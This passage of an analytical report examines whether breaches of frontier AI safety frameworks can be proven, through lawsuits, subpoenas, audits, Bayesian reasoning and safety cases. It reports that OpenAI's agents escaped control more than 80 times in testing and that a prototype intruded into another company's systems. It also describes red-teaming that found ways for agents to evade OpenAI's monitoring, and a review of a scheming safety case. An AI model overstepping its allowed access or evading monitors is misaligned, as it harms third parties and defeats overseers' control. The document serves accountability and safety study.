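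Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, which is legally enforceable. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes it as a request for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke the Alabama Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws by failing to ensure the safety of its products. It has not disclosed what OpenAI handed over or whether the investigation found a violation.

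California served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the state's November complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

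California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The caption cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state could try to argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice. The state could also win without relying on SB 53, by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its monitoring records. OpenAI has already conceded that its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the intrusion.

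The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Four nonprofits have sued under the same law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the July intrusion and other incidents in which the companies' models acted without human control. Like the state, they can describe these incidents without proving that any model had reached a threshold.

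### Why compelled documents change the problem

An outsider can learn little from a company's refusal to publish a test log, because innocent and guilty companies both keep most of their logs private. A refusal means more once a court has ordered disclosure. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a log shows a breach. Suppose also that a company would defy the order 40% of the time if the log were damaging, and 5% of the time if it were harmless. After a refusal, the probability that the log is damaging is

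(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 77%.

The result depends on the company having few innocent reasons to refuse. If it would withhold a harmless log 30% of the time to protect trade secrets or details of unpatched flaws, the probability rises only to about 36%. Judges can remove most of these reasons with a protective order, which limits who may see the material. In California, jurors who decide that a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence may conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party.

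Lawyers can also question employees under oath about who set a pass mark, when, and who objected. They may be able to have the model tested too, because California's rules let a party to a lawsuit ask to inspect, test or sample things the other side controls, including electronic data. OpenAI still has the prototype's weights, so an expert could in principle run the controlled trial that METR and Redwood could not. A judge might well refuse, since the trial would mean switching on a model that has already broken into another company, but running the trial in a properly isolated environment would be the most direct way to find out whether the prototype was Critical.

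In an ordinary civil case, the accuser generally has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. An accuser with four independent elements, each 80% likely, would win, although the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. It makes a substantive breach easier to establish in court than if the accuser had to show that the whole claim was probably true, so a judgment against a developer would not always show that a breach probably happened.

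Legal powers to compel evidence have limits. Companies can keep confidential legal advice out of court, which gives them a reason to involve lawyers early in any discussion of whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can also delay, and the model may be several generations old by the time a court settles a dispute over documents. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less down. An investigator who finds few records then has to decide whether the company was hiding something or just made its decision in a meeting.

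### What auditors may decide

Auditors can work faster than courts, but most have less power. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were right. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its policy, it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late. A third-party reviewer who checked the dates would also have found the delay, but would have had no mandate to judge whether the tests were too easy.

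*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes making such reviews standard and lays out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who should conduct them, what reviewers may see and how much they publish. Its main argument is that reviews could make companies more likely to keep their promises and give outsiders some assurance that they have. Reviews also cost money and risk damaging a company's reputation and leaking its secrets.

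The table compares the powers of the main reviewers.

| Reviewer | Access to records | May re-run tests? | May overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian attorney general and courts | By subpoena or court order | With the company's consent or a judge's permission | A court can find a violation and impose penalties |
| EU AI Office | By legal demand | Yes, under certain conditions | It can require safeguards, restrict a model and impose fines |
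| Reviewer under Anthropic's 2024 policy | What Anthropic provides | No, procedures only | No |
| METR | What the developer agrees to | Often, on agreed terms | No, but it can disagree in public |
| Auditors under the White House timetable | Depends on contracts and on standards due in January 2027 | The same | The same |

METR's completed reviews go further than checking procedures. METR disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe the speed-up in AI research, and later produced its own estimate from the company's data. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which METR published in October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to watch its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial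 and error) when their work began. An accuser can rarely get such direct evidence about safeguards. But METR was not deciding whether OpenAI had complied with its framework, and neither company had to accept METR's conclusions.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the standards require. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Nobody can judge this arrangement until the first audits are finished.

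An auditor who can't re-run a test can still check how the developer scored it. Suppose the developer wrongly marked 5% of its test transcripts as failures. If an auditor reads 60 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

That takes a few days of work and no access to the model. It would not reveal that the developer had given the model too few attempts or poor tools, because in that case the transcripts would accurately record a weak test.

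How much an auditor can decide also depends on how the developer wrote its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, defines one hacking threshold as solving, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An auditor with the test results could check whether a model met this threshold without relying on anyone's holistic judgment. METR stresses that its thresholds are only examples, and an eight-hour challenge may not represent a real attack well.

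In biology, several developers have already treated particular models as possibly dangerous. Under the template, a new model with similar scores on the same kinds of test is presumed to have reached the threshold unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, shows otherwise. An auditor could then overturn a determination by comparing two sets of scores, and a developer that disagreed would have to pay for the slow study.

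## Whether a claim of substantive breach is unfalsifiable

For most thresholds in a voluntary safety framework, some possible evidence could prove that a developer committed a substantive breach, so the developer's claim to have complied tells the public something. A sceptic who calls these frameworks empty because no possible evidence could prove a breach is nearly right about thresholds that depend on the developer's own finding.

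### What would contradict each side

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this property to separate science from other kinds of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no amount of experience can prove a universal law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. A developer's claim of compliance has the same form, because the developer is in effect saying that none of its models has ever been over a threshold without the required safeguards. One such model would prove the claim wrong.

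The accuser makes the opposite kind of claim about capability, that some method exists for getting the model to do the dangerous thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a statement that nobody can show to be false, since a unicorn could always be somewhere people haven't looked. Similarly, if a developer tried a thousand prompts without success, the accuser could reply that an untried one would work, so the accusation risks being unfalsifiable.

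An accuser can make the claim falsifiable by limiting it, for instance to what three people with $100,000 could have got the model to do by its release date. If competent testers tried hard within those limits and failed, their failure would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer can also refute the accusation without testing the model, by producing dated records that show adequate safeguards were in place.

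Some claims can't be tested even in principle, while others can't be tested with the evidence outsiders have. A claim is untestable in principle if an investigator with every log, every checkpoint and unlimited computing power still couldn't say whether a model had crossed the threshold, because nobody had decided what the words meant. If she could say, outsiders merely lack access. The dispute over the July prototype involves both problems. A controlled trial could show whether a single copy of the model can carry out a whole attack, but outsiders can't run one because OpenAI holds the weights. Even with the weights, they couldn't use a trial to find out how many systems count as "many", because that depends on how the term is defined.

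No evidence could force a developer to admit a breach, but requiring such evidence is also too strict, because no evidence could force a physicist to abandon a theory either. Popper accepted that scientists can always blame an awkward result on a faulty measurement, and that every test ends with people deciding to accept some plain statement of fact. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and which a court can later overturn. But a physicist's theory is also judged by other people, while under a voluntary framework only the developer judges whether it has committed a breach.

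Popper also offered a way to judge excuses for failed predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet had to be and found Neptune in 1846. Popper thought this was a legitimate way to save a theory because it led to a new prediction that could have failed, whereas an excuse that leads to no new prediction only protects the theory from criticism.

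OpenAI's February reply to the Midas Project meets this standard fairly well. It implied that OpenAI would have misalignment safeguards ready for the first model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The July intrusion tested that prediction, and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring count against it unless the company can show that its tests were not a "large-scale internal deployment".

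### Which thresholds evidence can contradict

Evidence about a model is least useful for proving a breach when the duty depends on the developer's own finding. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its lighter safeguards if "we determine that the model is sufficiently below" the thresholds. If Anthropic had sincerely determined this and someone had then used the model to build a weapon, Anthropic would have been wrong about the model but would still have kept its promise. Its internal records could still have contradicted a claim of compliance, but only with evidence about the company rather than the model. Knowing that Anthropic had complied would therefore not have helped much in judging whether the model was dangerous.

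A claim that a model falls below a vague threshold is easier to contradict than it looks, because vague words still have clear cases. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. If help from a later model raised that share to 90%, the help would clearly be "meaningful", whereas if it raised the share to 7%, it clearly would not be. A developer that places its model below such a threshold is therefore making a claim that a result like 90% would contradict.

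Models improve in steps, and a developer makes its hardest decisions when a model is neither clearly below nor clearly above a threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this range a "zone of ambiguity". More data would give a better estimate of how much a model helps novices, but someone would still have to judge whether that much help is "meaningful".

A developer can also deny a breach if its thresholds compare a model with its rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. An accuser must therefore prove both that Meta's model can do something dangerous and that other tools couldn't. People can at least investigate what other models could do on a given date. But Meta's model could drop below the threshold because a competitor released something equally dangerous. The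 Frontier Model Forum warns that this kind of comparison can produce "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger and none adds enough to count.

A breach is easiest to prove when the threshold is tied to a stated test. If a framework requires certain safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a named test, a dated log showing a score of 55% would prove a breach if the developer released the model without those safeguards. The developer could dispute whether the log was genuine, but not what the threshold meant. Proving the breach would not, however, prove that the model was dangerous.

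The developer can also change the test. Anthropic's original policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, and in 2024 the company used different ones. In a statement quoted in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it conceded that, on one reading, the policy also required it to update the text. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, and they may well have been, but outsiders who had hoped to hold the company to the original tasks could no longer count on getting results for them.

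### Evidence of a crossing and the replies to it

Four kinds of evidence could show that a model crossed a threshold. The developer could reply to each, and there is a way to check each reply.

| Evidence | Reply still open to the developer | How to check the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself later finds a crossing | The model improved after the date in question, or newer tools brought out the ability | Run the later tests on a checkpoint from that date, using tools that existed then |
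| Outsiders demonstrate the ability | They used a later version, had expert help, or attacked targets that weren't "hardened" | Agree on the targets beforehand, and record the version, the tools and any help |
| Someone leaks internal records | The records are incomplete, or later tests replaced them | Let a trusted third party compare them with the full test log |
| The model causes a real incident | Many copies worked together, or the victim's defences were weak | Repeat the attack in isolation, with one copy of the model and a comparable target |

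The developer's own finding that its model crossed a threshold is the hardest evidence to dismiss, because nobody can accuse the company of exaggerating to hurt itself. But a company has some control over when it announces a finding. If it also announces that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra, the finding proves that the model crossed the threshold but not that the company committed a breach. Incidents are messier evidence than tests, but they are valuable to an accuser because companies have much less control over their timing.

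Every reply in the table is a factual claim that the developer is usually in the best position to check. For example, a developer might attribute a break-in to the pooled work of several agents. That reply deserves to be taken seriously if the developer then tests a single agent, but it deserves much less weight if the developer could run that test safely and doesn't.

### How far evidence should move an outsider

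An outsider who can't prove a crossing can still work out how strongly to suspect one. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model crossed ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not).

Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, which is odds of 0.25. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) If new evidence is three times likelier when the threshold has been crossed, the odds become 0.75 and the probability is

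0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%.

If the evidence is twenty times likelier, the odds become 5 and the probability is

5 / 6 ≈ 83%.

The difference between these two results can come entirely from what weaker models can do. Suppose 60% of models above the threshold could carry out a certain attack. If 20% of models below it could too, a model above the threshold is three times as likely to be capable of the attack as one below it. If only 3% could, it is twenty times as likely. An accuser therefore strengthens their case a lot by showing that a weaker model would have failed.

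This affects how much people should have learned from the July intrusion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argued that the models' ability to do this was unsurprising given earlier expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. If so, a well-informed outsider should have started above 20% and updated less on the news. If people already expected models rated High to manage such an attack, the attack is weaker evidence that the prototype was Critical.

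By the same arithmetic, the charge that a claim of compliance is uninformative would be true only if the developer were equally likely to announce "below the threshold" whether or not the model had crossed it. Suppose instead that the developer would announce this 95% of the time when the model was below the threshold and 80% of the time when it had crossed. The announcement would then lower the outsider's estimate of the chance of a crossing from 20% to about 17%. If the 80% were 30% instead, the estimate would fall to about 7%. OpenAI's finding about Astra is some evidence that the company will report a crossing, so it should make people slightly more willing to believe OpenAI when it places a model below a threshold.

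At a 43% probability that the model crossed the threshold, a journalist has good reason to ask for the test logs and a regulator has good reason to demand them, but neither could fairly announce a crossing. At 83%, an outsider could reasonably assume a crossing when deciding how far to trust the company. A breach is still less likely than a crossing, because the safeguards may have been adequate. If the outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that they were inadequate, given a crossing, the probability of a breach is 0.83 × 0.7, or about 58%, which justifies suspicion but is far from proof.

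### Proposals for making breaches testable

Other industries set numerical limits on risk itself. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year. AI safety frameworks typically have no such figures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a company that sets a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

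They also put the objections fairly. Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Experience won't expose a low estimate quickly, either. Suppose the limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the true risk is ten times higher. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%,

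so a good safety record would be almost no evidence that the company had respected the limit. Engineers get round this by testing parts of an aircraft separately. Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar for biological attacks, with different experts each estimating the added risk at one stage, such as acquiring the weapon or releasing it. They conclude that for now numerical limits should inform decisions, and help companies choose capability thresholds, without settling either by themselves.

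**Tests fixed in advance.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. This is close to Popper's requirement that different people be able to check the facts behind a refutation. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to tell the authorities when a model crosses one. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) recommends that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require the materials needed to evaluate a safety claim, including any claim that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. But a conference can enforce this only on papers submitted to it, and developers publish most of their threshold determinations in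 system cards.

The main objection is that fixed tests go out of date or turn out to measure the wrong thing, so a developer must be free to replace them. The developer could keep that freedom and still be accountable by running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both scores. Critics could then see whether the change had moved the threshold.

**Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. The developer has to make the argument, so it carries the burden of proof. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups:

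- inability (the model can't cause the harm)
- control (other measures would stop it)
- trustworthiness (it could cause the harm but wouldn't)
- deference (trusted AI advisers judge it safe).

Only an inability argument depends on the model being below the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments and that later ones will need other arguments, because models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to defend its safeguards, and an accuser no longer has to prove the capability.

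Good safety cases also state what could refute them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a trial safety case about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, and attaches to its claims "defeaters", or statements of what could undermine them. An outsider who established that a defeater was true could say exactly which part of the argument had failed.

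The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that building one is "an example of motivated reasoning", and that a developer arguing that its model can't hack may choose tasks that are less likely to reveal the ability. The best remedy is probably to have outsiders attack the argument before anyone relies on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's safety case on whether its models can scheme (secretly work against their operators).

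**Default classification.** The last proposal is to make precautionary classification a rule, so that a model counts as over the threshold until the developer shows that it isn't. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was close to this. An accuser could have proved a breach by showing that Anthropic had kept the lighter safeguards without justifying them, regardless of what the model could do. Of the four proposals, this one helps an accuser most, because the accuser would no longer have to prove that the model is over the threshold, which is the hardest part for outsiders to prove.

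A developer can never strictly rule a capability out, because failing to find it doesn't prove it is absent, so the rule needs a stated level of confidence. Suppose the developer initially puts the probability that its model has crossed the threshold at 20% and must get it below 5%. It would need evidence about five times more likely to come from a model below the threshold than from one above it. Quick tests that nearly every model passes can't provide that. The developer would then have to run slower studies or treat each new model as dangerous, including some that are harmless.

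Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible". If the highest thresholds require such security, a company that couldn't rule out having crossed one would have to stop. Anthropic had committed to pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but in February 2026 it restructured the policy before reaching that point. It argued that some safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called retreats of this kind by several companies a "moving goalpost". Both the argument and the criticism seem fair. A company has a strong reason to rewrite a voluntary rule that can stop it, and none of these four proposals prevents that.

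### The view that thresholds are planning tools

Many people who write frameworks would say that this inquiry misunderstands what frameworks are for. OpenAI wrote in its August announcement about Astra that it had created the Preparedness Framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and for planning its response. Anthropic describes its original policy partly as a "forcing function", a way of making its own staff build safeguards in time. On this view, a threshold is like a hospital's plan for an epidemic. The plan needs to get staff to act early, and it can be useful even if nobody can say exactly when an outbreak becomes an epidemic.

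There are good reasons to hold this view. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. A company that expected lawyers to examine every phrase might promise less, or set thresholds so high that it could never be caught crossing one. Popper himself thought that untestable ideas could be valuable and could become testable later, as Copernicus's theory did once astronomers worked out how to check it. The same may have been true of thresholds written in 2023 for models that didn't yet exist.

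Anthropic's policy now partly adopts the planning view. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments, and it promises to grade its own progress towards them. One goal is to keep comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for signs of problems. An investigator would find such records very useful, even though the goal isn't binding.

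But developers also treat their frameworks as standards. When OpenAI told the public that Astra was safe enough to release under the Preparedness Framework, it was claiming to have met one. A company that wants credit for meeting its standard can't fairly tell a critic that the standard was only a planning aid. The laws that now require frameworks also make it harder to argue that they are only plans, at least for the documents that companies designate as official.

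People can also judge a plan without proving a breach, by asking whether the company was ready when the danger arrived. OpenAI did fairly well in biology, where it set out extra safeguards and testing in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold. It did worse in cybersecurity, where it had specified no safeguards for Critical models in advance and had to pause some work on Astra while it strengthened its controls.
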